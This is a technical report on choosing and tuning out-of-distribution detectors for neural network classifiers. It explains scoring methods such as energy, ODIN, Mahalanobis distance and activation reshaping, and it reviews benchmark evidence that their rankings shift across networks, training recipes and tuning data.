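# Automatic selection and tuning of out-of-distribution monitors for neural networks

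## What a monitor computes and which settings it has

An out-of-distribution monitor is a procedure that runs alongside a trained neural network, gives every input a score and raises an alarm when the input looks unlike the network's training data. Many papers call it a detector. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) counted more than a hundred recent papers on the subject and brought 40 methods into one code base in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a public benchmark for these monitors. Most monitors have numerical settings that someone must choose before use, and values that suit one network can work poorly for another. In automatic selection and tuning, a program takes a network and some data, chooses a monitor and its settings, and returns the monitor ready to run.

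*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software tool for selecting and tuning monitors, gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier trained only on pictures from Nevada. On the road, its camera may pick up a sign in the rain, a European sign, or a billboard with an elephant on it. The classifier must output one of the classes it learned, so it labels the elephant a speed limit or a stop sign, perhaps with high confidence. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a network behaves correctly, does not help much here. According to the paper, it takes too much computation for networks of practical size and mostly covers small neighbourhoods around known inputs, which may include a sign in the rain but not the elephant billboard. A monitor is an alternative that takes little computation.

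### In-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs

In-distribution (ID) data resemble the network's training data, here photographs of Nevada signs. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ from the training data in a way that makes the network's answer unreliable. The elephant is clearly OOD. A sign in light rain is harder to categorize because it looks different, but the network may still classify it correctly.

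Researchers differ on which inputs a monitor should flag. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should catch wrong predictions, whatever the input looks like, and that comparing monitors on OOD data can miss the one that catches errors best. Zhang and colleagues count only new classes as OOD, and add a harder test in which slightly corrupted or restyled images of known classes still count as ID. On ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, most monitors lost more than 10 points in that test, which suggests that they also flag familiar objects in an unfamiliar style. Treating every image from another dataset as OOD can also mislead. Azeem and colleagues show a picture from a traffic-sign dataset that a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) might correctly label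 "truck". Counting that picture as OOD penalises a monitor for accepting a correct answer.

OOD data are called near OOD if they resemble the training data and far OOD if they do not. For a network that reads handwritten digits, Japanese characters are near OOD and photographs of textures are far OOD. Near OOD data are harder to detect. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC (defined below) of 75.89% on near OOD data and 89.47% on far OOD data for the energy score monitor.

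### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The score is the number by which a monitor ranks inputs from normal to unusual. In this report, a higher score means a more unusual input, although many papers use the opposite sign. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches the threshold.

For a given threshold, the detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that trigger an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that do. Lowering the threshold can only raise both, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

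Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare monitors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose three ID inputs score 1, 2 and 3, and two OOD inputs score 2.5 and 4. The OOD input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one ID and one OOD input, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

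FPR95 describes a single point on the curve. It is the share of OOD inputs that the monitor accepts when the threshold lets 95% of ID inputs through. With 1,000 ordinary signs and 1,000 billboards, an FPR95 of 4% means 50 false alarms and 40 missed billboards.

The "FPR" in FPR95 stands for false positive rate, and what counts as a false positive depends on which class a paper calls positive. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, take ID as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues take OOD as positive, so a false positive is a false alarm. A reader should check the convention before comparing FPR95 values across papers. AUROC does not depend on the convention, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) show in *A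 Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

### Monitors that read the network's outputs

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, called a logit. For an input x and K classes, write the logits as f₁(x), …, f_K(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest monitor, the maximum softmax probability. It raises an alarm when the largest pᵢ falls below a threshold, and it has no other settings.

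Its weakness is that networks can assign high probabilities to meaningless inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%. The monitor still reached an AUROC of 90% on the same noise, because real digits tended to get even higher probabilities. A score doesn't have to be an accurate estimate of confidence, as long as it ranks inputs in the right order.

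Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the top probability with a quantity that they call energy:

E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

The temperature T is a positive number. Ordinary training lowers the energy of the training inputs, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Liu and colleagues describe the score as parameter-free, which is true once T is fixed, for instance at 1.

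Energy can distinguish inputs that have the same maximum softmax probability. For example, a three-class classifier might output logits (6, 1, 0) for input A and (3, −2, −3) for input B. For A, the exponentials are 403.43, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 407.15. The maximum softmax probability is 403.43/407.15 = 0.991, and the energy with T = 1 is −log 407.15 = −6.01. Each of B's logits is 3 lower than A's, which divides all the exponentials by the same factor. That factor cancels in the softmax, so B also gets 0.991 and no softmax threshold can separate the two inputs. B's energy is −3.01, so an energy threshold of −4.5 flags B and accepts A.

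The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. This is −6.01 + 6 for A and −3.01 + 3 for B, so both come to −0.01. Familiar inputs tend to have a low energy and a large top logit, so adding the two cancels much of the difference a monitor needs to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, where a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

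Averaged over six OOD datasets, replacing the softmax score with energy cut the FPR95 on that network from 51.04% to 33.01%. The AUROC improved much less, from 90.90% to 91.88%, and on two of the six datasets the score with the better FPR95 had the worse AUROC. On textures, for example, energy lowered the FPR95 from 59.28% to 52.79% but also lowered the AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22%. A program would therefore choose energy for textures if it selected by FPR95, but the softmax score if it selected by AUROC.

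Liang and colleagues kept the softmax and changed what goes into it. Their monitor, ODIN, divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax:

Sᵢ(x; T) = exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

It then alters the input slightly. ODIN computes the gradient of the top class's log-probability with respect to the pixels and moves each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises this probability:

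x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S_top(x; T))

ODIN passes the altered image through the network again and raises an alarm if the top softmax value is low. Liang and colleagues observed that the alteration tends to raise this value more for ID images than for OOD images. ODIN needs a gradient computation and a second pass for every input.

Changing the temperature alone does not separate inputs A and B. At T = 10 both get a top softmax value of 0.464, because adding a constant to all logits does not change the softmax at any temperature. A high temperature does give the smaller logits more weight. At T = 1 the score depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and the second-largest, whereas at T = 1,000 it depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and all the others.

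ODIN's internal settings are the temperature T and ε. Liang and colleagues tried 210 combinations, with ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 values of ε from 0 to 0.004. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on cropped TinyImageNet images, the tuned monitor lowered the FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. They picked the settings on 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset as the test images, which nobody can do in deployment, though they also report that the choice of tuning images seemed not to matter. Zhang and colleagues tuned on classes that do not occur in the test data. On CIFAR-10, ODIN reached a near-OOD AUROC of 82.87%, compared with 88.03% for the plain maximum softmax probability. Their networks and OOD datasets also differed from Liang's, so tuning may not fully explain why ODIN did worse than the plain softmax score in their study.

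### Distances between features

A layer's activations are the values its neurons take for a given input. The vector of these values is often called the input's features, and similar inputs tend to have similar features. A monitor can therefore measure how far a new input's features are from those of the training data.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the features of each class c as a Gaussian cloud. They compute the mean μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes the spread of the features and which all classes share. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the input's features φ(x) to the nearest class:

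M(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The inverse covariance scales distance by the data's spread in each direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25, and the class mean is (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but their scores are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16, because a deviation of 2 is ordinary in the first feature and very rare in the second.

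This monitor has more settings to tune than any output score. One is the layer. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often separated ID from OOD better than the last one, depending on the OOD dataset. They therefore compute a score at several layers and take a weighted sum. A logistic regression learns the weights from validation examples, and layers that do not help get weights of nearly zero. They also perturb the input as ODIN does, which makes the noise size ε another setting.

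The k-nearest-neighbour monitor makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud. As *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes it, the score is the distance from the input's features to the k-th closest training example:

D_k(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x₍ₖ₎)‖

where x₍ₖ₎ is that training example. The settings are k and the layer that supplies the features. With k = 1, a single odd training image can make a strange input look familiar. A very large k has the opposite fault: if a rare kind of sign has fewer than k training images, the distance reaches beyond them to other signs, and the monitor flags normal inputs. The monitor also has to keep the training features in memory and search them for every input, while the Mahalanobis monitor keeps only the means and one matrix per layer.

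### Reshaped activations

ReAct and ASH change the activations inside the network and then compute an output score, such as energy, from the logits that result. Monitizer's *Implemented Monitors*, the documentation of the tool, describes ReAct as clipping high activations in the penultimate layer, where OOD inputs can produce abnormally large values that make the network overconfident. For each activation hᵢ and a clipping level c, the new value is

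h′ᵢ = min(hᵢ, c)

The settings are the clipping threshold c and the layer to clip. Clipping has no effect if c is very high, and it flattens the in-distribution (ID) inputs as well if c is very low.

ASH (activation shaping) sets all activations below a chosen percentile to zero. (The documentation incorrectly describes it as pruning the highest values.) Depending on the variant, ASH then leaves the remaining values unchanged, scales them up, or spreads the total evenly among them. Its settings are the layer, the percentile and the variant.

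Suppose a layer has the activations (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.1, 4.0). ReAct with c = 1.5 turns them into (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.1, 1.5). ASH, if it prunes the lowest 60%, turns them into (0, 0, 0, 1.1, 4.0). ReAct lowers the largest value, whereas ASH keeps it and sets the three smallest to zero. Neither method changes the network's predictions if the system runs the unaltered activations in parallel for classification.

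### Regions of activation values seen in training

The monitors so far all produce a graded score. Researchers in formal methods, the field that proves properties of software, started from a yes-or-no question: has the network ever been in this state before? Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, answer it with boxes. They run the network on its training data and record the activations at a chosen layer for every input that the network classifies correctly. Within each class, a clustering algorithm sorts these records into groups, and it keeps adding groups until the fit improves by less than a limit τ. Each group then gets the tightest box that contains it. For neuron i, the box is the interval

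[lᵢ, uᵢ] = [smallest value in the group, largest value in the group]

At run time the network predicts a class, and the monitor accepts the prediction only if the layer's activations fall inside one of the boxes for that class. In a toy network with two neurons, Henzinger and colleagues obtain the intervals [0, 0.04] and [0.27, 0.39] for one class. If the network predicts this class, the monitor accepts activations of (0.03, 0.30) but raises an alarm for (0.03, 0.45). It also raises an alarm for (0.40, 0.48), although these activations are normal for the other class.

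The user has to choose which layers to monitor, the limit τ and a margin by which to enlarge the boxes. Henzinger and colleagues used τ = 0.07 for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. For German traffic signs, they raised τ to 0.3 and enlarged every box by 10% because each sign had fewer than 1,000 training images, too few to fill out the boxes. Monitoring several layers and accepting an input only if it passes at all of them catches more novelties but also tends to raise more false alarms.

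Azeem and colleagues leave the box monitor out of their AUROC comparison because it has no single threshold. Henzinger and colleagues had already computed, for an input outside the boxes, the factor by which a box would have to grow to contain the input. This factor can serve as a score with a single threshold. On handwritten digits with five known and five unknown classes, enlarging the boxes by a factor of 0.09 was enough to remove all false alarms.

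According to the tool's documentation, the Gaussian monitor models neurons' activations with Gaussians and looks for deviations from them at run time. For a neuron with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, a natural measure of deviation is |hᵢ − μᵢ|/σᵢ. A single outlier in the training images can greatly enlarge a box, but it changes the mean and standard deviation only slightly if there are many other images. The settings are the layers and the thresholds, and the monitor also needs a rule for combining results across neurons. A related monitor in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) raises an alarm when too many neurons fall outside their bounds. The paper also notes that such methods mostly leave open which layer to monitor.

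### The p-value of an input

An energy of −3.01 and a Mahalanobis score of 16 have no common scale. A p-value gives them one. Set aside n ID inputs that played no part in training the network or fitting the monitor, and score them. These are the calibration inputs. The p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

Suppose exactly one of 99 calibration signs has an energy of −3.01 or higher. A new input with an energy of −3.01 then has p = (1 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.02. Each added 1 counts the new input itself, so p is never zero.

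If the new input is ID and comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores (ties aside). A monitor that raises an alarm at p ≤ 0.05 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, averaged over random draws of the calibration inputs, whichever score it uses. The detection rate has no such guarantee, since even a useless score produces valid p-values. Small calibration sets limit how strict the alarm can be. With 19 calibration inputs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, so an alarm set to p ≤ 0.01 would never go off.

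### The three choices that a program must make

An automated program has to choose a monitor, fix its internal settings and set a threshold. The threshold is the easiest to choose without an expert, because ID data are enough to control false alarms. For example, Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that a high fraction of ID inputs passes. More careful methods exist for cases where the false alarm rate must stay controlled over time or across several monitors.

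ID data are enough to measure how often a monitor raises a false alarm, but not how often it detects OOD inputs. Comparing monitors or their internal settings therefore usually requires a tuning set with ID examples and either OOD examples or stand-ins for them. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so you can compare candidates by AUROC before choosing one. For each monitor, Zhang and colleagues try a list of settings, keep the one with the best AUROC on validation data, and only then run the test.

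Software does not always classify these choices in the same way. How much a box is enlarged is a setting if the user fixes it in advance, but a threshold if the user varies it to reach a given false alarm rate. For the k-nearest-neighbour monitor, Monitizer lists the threshold as the only parameter, so its search cannot vary k. For the energy monitor, it lists the temperature, which Liu and colleagues do not count as a parameter.

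A program that picks a monitor before tuning the candidates may discard the best one. Lee and colleagues compared monitors on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as OOD data and a threshold that accepted 95% of ID inputs. With one layer and no input noise, the Mahalanobis monitor detected 54.51% of the house numbers, while ODIN detected 86.55%. Adding only input noise raised the Mahalanobis monitor's detection rate to 92.26%, combining only layers raised it to 91.45%, and doing both raised it to 96.42%.

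## Why a monitor that works on one network can fail on another

Papers that introduce a monitor usually report that it beats older ones on a few datasets. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested whether such results hold on other data. They trained a ResNet-34 on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They then compared the maximum softmax probability, ODIN and the Mahalanobis monitor on five or six OOD datasets per network, for a total of 16 pairs of training and OOD datasets. To imitate a user who has no OOD data, they fixed the settings beforehand: a temperature of 1,000 for ODIN, a single late layer for the Mahalanobis monitor, and no input noise for either.

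No monitor had the highest AUROC on all 16 pairs. The Mahalanobis monitor had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 pairs and than the softmax score on 14. Swapping the ID and OOD datasets could reverse the order. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the Mahalanobis monitor reached 89.7% and ODIN 85.6%. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, ODIN reached 78.5% and the Mahalanobis monitor 75.3%.

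The amount of training data also mattered. When Tajwar and colleagues kept only a tenth of each training set, the Mahalanobis monitor beat ODIN on 3 pairs instead of 12. They attribute the drop to the covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate. For a layer of 512 neurons, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and a tenth of CIFAR-10 is only 5,000 images. Counting wins can mislead, however, because it ignores their size. On the reduced CIFAR-10 with house numbers as OOD data, the Mahalanobis monitor scored 89.7%, while ODIN scored 55.5%, barely better than guessing.

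### A toy case

Tajwar and colleagues also built two small datasets in the plane, to show that such reversals can come from the data and not from details of the code. The first has two ID classes, clustered around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and a cluster of OOD points around (6.5, 6.5). A linear classifier that treats the two classes symmetrically draws its boundary halfway between them, along the line x + y = −12. The difference between its two logits is a(x + y + 12) for some positive number a, so the maximum softmax probability is

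p(x, y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a·|x + y + 12|))

If a = 0.5, then |x + y + 12| = 8 and p = 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982 at the centre of either ID class. At the centre of the OOD cluster, |x + y + 12| = 25 and p = 1/(1 + e⁻¹²·⁵) = 0.999996. The classifier is most confident about the OOD points because they lie furthest from its boundary, and the softmax monitor gets an AUROC of 0%. A different temperature would not help, since with two classes it only changes a.

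A monitor that measures the distance to the nearest training point gets 100% here. The OOD centre is 8.5·√2 ≈ 12 units from the nearer class centre, whereas an ID point usually has a training point within a fraction of a unit.

The distance monitor fails on the other toy dataset, scoring only 32.5%. Nine points of one ID class form a ring with neighbours 1.7 units apart, and six more points of that class sit far from the ring, about 1.1 units from the OOD cluster. This puts the OOD points closer to a training point than many ID test points are. But the OOD points also lie near the class boundary, so the softmax monitor scores 100%. The classifiers label every ID test point correctly in both datasets, so their accuracy can't be used to choose between the monitors.

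### Larger benchmarks and specialised data

Zhang and colleagues found no single winner either, with many more monitors and a separate validation set for tuning. They compared 20 monitors that work on an already trained classifier, using four ID datasets with near and far OOD data for each. Six different monitors came first in at least one of the eight comparisons. Some of their AUROC values, in per cent, are:

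| Monitor | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 89.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| k-nearest-neighbour | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ReAct | 87.11 | 90.42 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.17 | 95.74 |

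ASH scores highest of the 20 monitors on ImageNet-1K but trails the plain softmax score by more than 12 points on CIFAR-10. On near OOD data, the k-nearest-neighbour monitor leads for CIFAR-10 but falls behind the softmax score for ImageNet-1K. The CIFAR-10 results use a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet-1K results use a ResNet-50, so the table doesn't show how much of the change in ranking comes from the network and how much from the data.

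Recent benchmarks also rank monitors differently from earlier work, although one points to a reliable family of monitors. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) draws its OOD images from the ImageNet-1K validation set and tests 21 monitors. For every network, some variant of the Mahalanobis monitor was the best or within 2.3 points of the best, while monitors that reshape activations or weights formed the weakest group. This ranking is nearly the opposite of the one Zhang and colleagues found on ImageNet-1K. Even so, no combination of monitor and network had an FPR95 below 64.4%. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of 3.1 million images, the top three monitors included GRAM, which compares correlations between activations with the range observed in training. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GRAM was among the weakest, scoring 58.66% on near OOD data for CIFAR-10.

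Monitors that do well on the standard image sets can fail on specialised data. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish four diseases and healthy leaves in the apple-leaf photographs of Plant Pathology 2021, with a balanced accuracy of 93.4%. Its softmax score had an AUROC of 77.5% on textures, 48.2% on cars and 41.5% on flowers, so it ranked a flower as more normal than a leaf more often than not. The energy score did no better on flowers, with 40.4%. Fine-tuning the network to raise the energy of 1,600 auxiliary OOD images increased that figure to 95.2% and lowered accuracy by about one point. Shah did not include a distance monitor, which might have done better without retraining.

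Results can be even worse outside image classification. On networks that predict properties of materials, the best monitor in *MOOD* (2026) that used no OOD labels had an average AUROC of 53.1%, though AUROC came close to 100% in individual settings.

### What changes when the network changes

Architecture alone can determine whether a monitor works. On Zhang and colleagues' leaderboard, the Mahalanobis monitor scores 79.04% on near OOD data for ImageNet-1K with a vision transformer and 55.44% with a ResNet-50. ASH and ReAct, the two best monitors on the ResNet-50, performed much worse on transformers. The transformers classified more accurately than the ResNet-50 but did not make OOD inputs noticeably easier to detect.

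The training recipe affects how well a monitor works even when the architecture and the data stay the same. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 monitors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. Averaged over the monitors, the AUROC rose with the network's accuracy up to the level of the original recipe, 76.19%, and declined slightly beyond it. ReAct's AUROC declined markedly, while GRAM's hardly changed. Krumpl and colleagues point to recipes such as MixUp, which trains on blends of two images. Such recipes compress the features, set more of them to zero and narrow the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD inputs overlap more. Sparser features can also make a monitor's setting useless. For example, if 70% of a layer's activations are already zero, setting ASH to prune the lowest 60% has no effect.

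In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different augmentations (random changes to the training images) and used house numbers as OOD data. With random cropping and padding, energy was the best of seven monitors at 93.45%. With MixUp, it was the worst at 29.08%, while the softmax score still reached 88.62%. The largest logit alone scored 51.27%, which suggests that after MixUp the gaps between the logits were still a useful signal but their overall level was not.

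Wrong labels in the training data are another cause, and a common one in practice. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 monitors on 396 classifiers, built from three architectures, 22 training sets with clean or noisy labels, three random seeds and two stopping points. On CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, energy scored 82.74% and GRAM 82.07% when the labels were clean. When human annotators had mislabelled 26.4% of the images, energy dropped to 72.99% and GRAM only to 80.05%. A network that learns from wrong labels makes more mistakes on ID images, and most monitors could not tell these mistakes from OOD inputs.

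The best layer to read also depends on the network and the data. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two versions of the Mahalanobis monitor, one that reads a single late layer and one that combines several layers. With clean labels, the single-layer version scored higher on CIFAR-10 (96.07% against 92.57%), while the combined version scored higher on Clothing1M, a set of photographs from shopping websites (95.36% against 87.12%).

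Finally, a setting may depend on the scale of the activations, which can differ between networks that make identical predictions. Suppose you double every activation in the penultimate layer and halve the weights that follow. The logits stay the same, and so do the scores of all monitors that read only the logits. But ReAct with a fixed clipping level of 1.5 now clips an activation that has grown from 1.2 to 2.4. A k-nearest-neighbour monitor that compares raw features needs twice the threshold, because all its distances double. The standard version first scales every feature vector to length 1, so its distances don't change. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't change either, because the covariance matrix grows along with the activations.

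*ReAct* (2021) avoids this problem by setting the clipping level at a percentile of the ID activations, but the percentile still has to be chosen. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) varied it from 10 to 99 and found that low values made detection worse. Shah had the same problem of scale with energy fine-tuning, which needs two target energies. He took both from the medians of the network's own energies instead of using the published values.

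### Seeds and other small details

Szyc and colleagues showed that the ranking of monitors can also depend on details that hardly affect accuracy and that few papers report. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of the accuracy was about 0.3 points. With house numbers as OOD data, the AUROC of the k-nearest-neighbour monitor differed by 50 points between the best and worst seeds, and its rank among seven monitors ranged from first to last.

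Three public versions of ResNet for CIFAR-10 had accuracies between 92.9% and 94.5%, but the AUROC of the largest logit on images of house numbers ranged from 70.13% to 88.99%. Splitting the data differently into training and test sets changed the ranking of the monitors, and so did stopping the training at a different epoch. Drawing different images from the same OOD dataset changed the AUROC by only about one point.

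Szyc and colleagues explain the instability by noting that separating classes is different from describing where the data lie. Retraining gives equally good class boundaries but can arrange the features differently, and 5,000 images per class are few for describing a space of about 2,000 dimensions. Monitors that read logits were steadier on that ResNet, where the softmax score varied by only 3.28 points over the ten seeds. They are not steadier on every network. On a language model fine-tuned to sort news articles, the softmax score varied by 35.68 points over eight seeds, while the k-nearest-neighbour monitor varied by 14.76.

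The 50-point spread is probably an extreme case. Over three training runs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of only 0.14 points for the k-nearest-neighbour monitor on far OOD data. They averaged over several OOD datasets and used a network with fewer features in its last hidden layer, and both choices would reduce the variation. Still, a user who retrains a network with a new seed cannot assume that the same monitor will remain a good choice.

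### How many settings there are to try

Someone with a new traffic-sign classifier therefore cannot simply look up the best monitor. Trying out all the candidates is the obvious alternative, but the number of settings grows quickly. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, count one parameter each for ReAct, ASH and the k-nearest-neighbour monitor. They count three for VRA, which treats low and high activations separately, and seven for PLF, a more flexible reshaping rule. With ten values per parameter, the number of candidates is

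- 10 for each of the three monitors with one parameter
- 10³ = 1,000 for VRA
- 10⁷ = 10,000,000 for PLF

If testing each candidate took one second, testing PLF's candidates alone would take about 116 days. These counts leave out choices such as the layer, and they sometimes differ between sources. For example, *VRA* (2023) lists two parameters for the basic version of its monitor.

Published defaults would save this work, but researchers chose them on other networks and data. The defaults for VRA, for example, were chosen on images of random noise. Defaults can also stop working when only the amount of training data changes. Tajwar and colleagues tested ODIN's noise size on a network trained on CIFAR-100, with images of house numbers as OOD data. The value that worked best with the full training set worked very poorly with a tenth of it, and vice versa. They conclude that an untuned noise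 size can make ODIN worse than the plain softmax score, so they set it to zero when they had no OOD data. Even when OOD data is available for tuning, Mondal and colleagues found that the rankings of monitors also change with the tuning set.

### When an untuned default is enough

Tuning doesn't always help much. Tajwar and colleagues tried 44 combinations of temperature and noise size for ODIN on the CIFAR-100 network. The best combination raised the AUROC from 81.2% to 96.2% when the OOD data was house numbers, but when it was CIFAR-10, no combination beat the default AUROC of 78.5%. They chose the best combination on the same pair of datasets they tested it on, so 15 points is an optimistic estimate of what a user could gain.

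Zhang and colleagues' results also show how well simple defaults perform. For each of six monitors, the table below gives the AUROC gap to the best of the 20 monitors, on whichever of the four ID datasets that gap is largest. Relative Mahalanobis is a variant of the Mahalanobis monitor that subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data.

| Monitor | Parameter to tune, once the layer is fixed | Largest gap, near OOD (points) | Largest gap, far OOD (points) |
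|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | none | 2.61 | 10.51 |
| Largest logit | none | 3.12 | 6.17 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | none | 1.18 | 9.36 |
| k-nearest-neighbour | number of neighbours | 7.07 | 5.56 |
| ReAct | clipping percentile | 3.53 | 3.06 |
| ASH | pruning percentile | 15.37 | 14.99 |

On near OOD data, the three monitors without parameters are always within about 3 points of the best monitor. A user who expects unfamiliar inputs to resemble the training data could reasonably pick relative Mahalanobis and skip the search. A search would gain even less than these gaps, because the best monitor can only be identified from the test data, and a program that selects on a tuning set will sometimes pick another. Choosing ASH because it leads on ImageNet-1K is riskier than using any of these three defaults, since ASH loses about 15 points on CIFAR-10.

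There is more reason to tune for far OOD data. All three defaults trail the best monitor by at least 6 points on ImageNet-1K, whereas ReAct, with one tuned parameter, never trails by more than 3.1. Small differences in AUROC can also accompany large ones in FPR95, as with energy's gain over the softmax score on CIFAR-10. A default can be close to the best monitor and still perform poorly. On near OOD data for ImageNet-1K, even the best monitor misranks more than one in five pairs of in-distribution and OOD inputs.

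A default monitor that does well on standard benchmarks may do worse on other data. On Clothing1M with clean labels, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured 75.81% for relative Mahalanobis, almost 20 points below the Mahalanobis monitor that combines several layers. In Shah's apple-leaf experiment, the softmax score was worse than guessing at detecting both cars and flowers, and only a test with such images could have revealed this.

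## Finding data to tune on when real anomalies are missing

A program that chooses ASH's pruning percentile for a traffic-sign classifier needs examples of unfamiliar inputs. Images of ordinary signs are easy to collect, but nobody has a representative sample of everything else that might appear in front of the camera. The program therefore tunes on substitutes, and the settings it chooses may not work on anomalies that look different.

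*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) showed that a monitor tuned on one outlier dataset often does worse on another. Earlier experiments typically used a pair of datasets, tuning a monitor to separate ID data from an outlier dataset and then testing it on other images from the same outlier dataset. Shafaei and colleagues used triplets instead, tuning on one outlier dataset and testing on another, preferably one with no classes in common. They compared 308 triplets with 46 pairs and found that the pairs gave over-optimistic results. Such results are especially likely for an ordinary classifier trained to separate the ID data from the tuning outliers, because those are the only outliers it sees in training.

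Careful researchers now use different outliers for tuning and testing. For example, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tunes on OOD images whose classes do not occur in the OOD test set, and notes that some earlier studies tuned on the test samples. Separating the two makes published comparisons fairer, but someone with a new network still has to find a tuning set.

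### Six classes of OOD data

Azeem and colleagues sort OOD data into six classes. Three are generated by a program that distorts ID images, and three are collected from other datasets. The table gives their examples for a network that classifies handwritten digits, with the AUROC of two untuned monitors in per cent.

| Class | Origin | Example | Energy | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | generated | inverted colours | 21 | 92 |
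| | | changed contrast | 41 | 51 |
| | | rotation | 61 | 59 |
| Noise | generated | Gaussian noise added to the digits | 65 | 56 |
| Wrong prediction | generated | digits altered to mislead the network | 94 | 87 |
| Unseen object | collected | Japanese characters | 82 | 84 |
| New environment | collected | photographed house numbers | 91 | 92 |
| New world | collected | animals and vehicles | 75 | 86 |

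Tuning on noisy digits would select the energy monitor, and tuning on inverted digits would select ReAct. Both choices are valid because each suits the kind of anomaly used for tuning. A user who knows which anomalies to expect, such as sensor noise in bad weather, can tune on the matching class.

The class used for tuning also affects the settings. Azeem and colleagues tuned the Gaussian and energy monitors on the digit network, first to detect Japanese characters and then to detect photographs from CIFAR-10, each time requiring them to accept at least 70% of ID images. After tuning on Japanese characters, energy detected more of the noisy digits than the Gaussian monitor did. After tuning on CIFAR-10, the Gaussian monitor detected 28.62% of them and energy 7.83%. This reversal is weak evidence of which monitor is better, because the Gaussian monitor also raised false alarms on 28.87% of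 ordinary digits, so it flagged noisy digits no more often than clean ones. Energy had a false alarm rate of 3.27%.

### Arguments for and against each kind of stand-in

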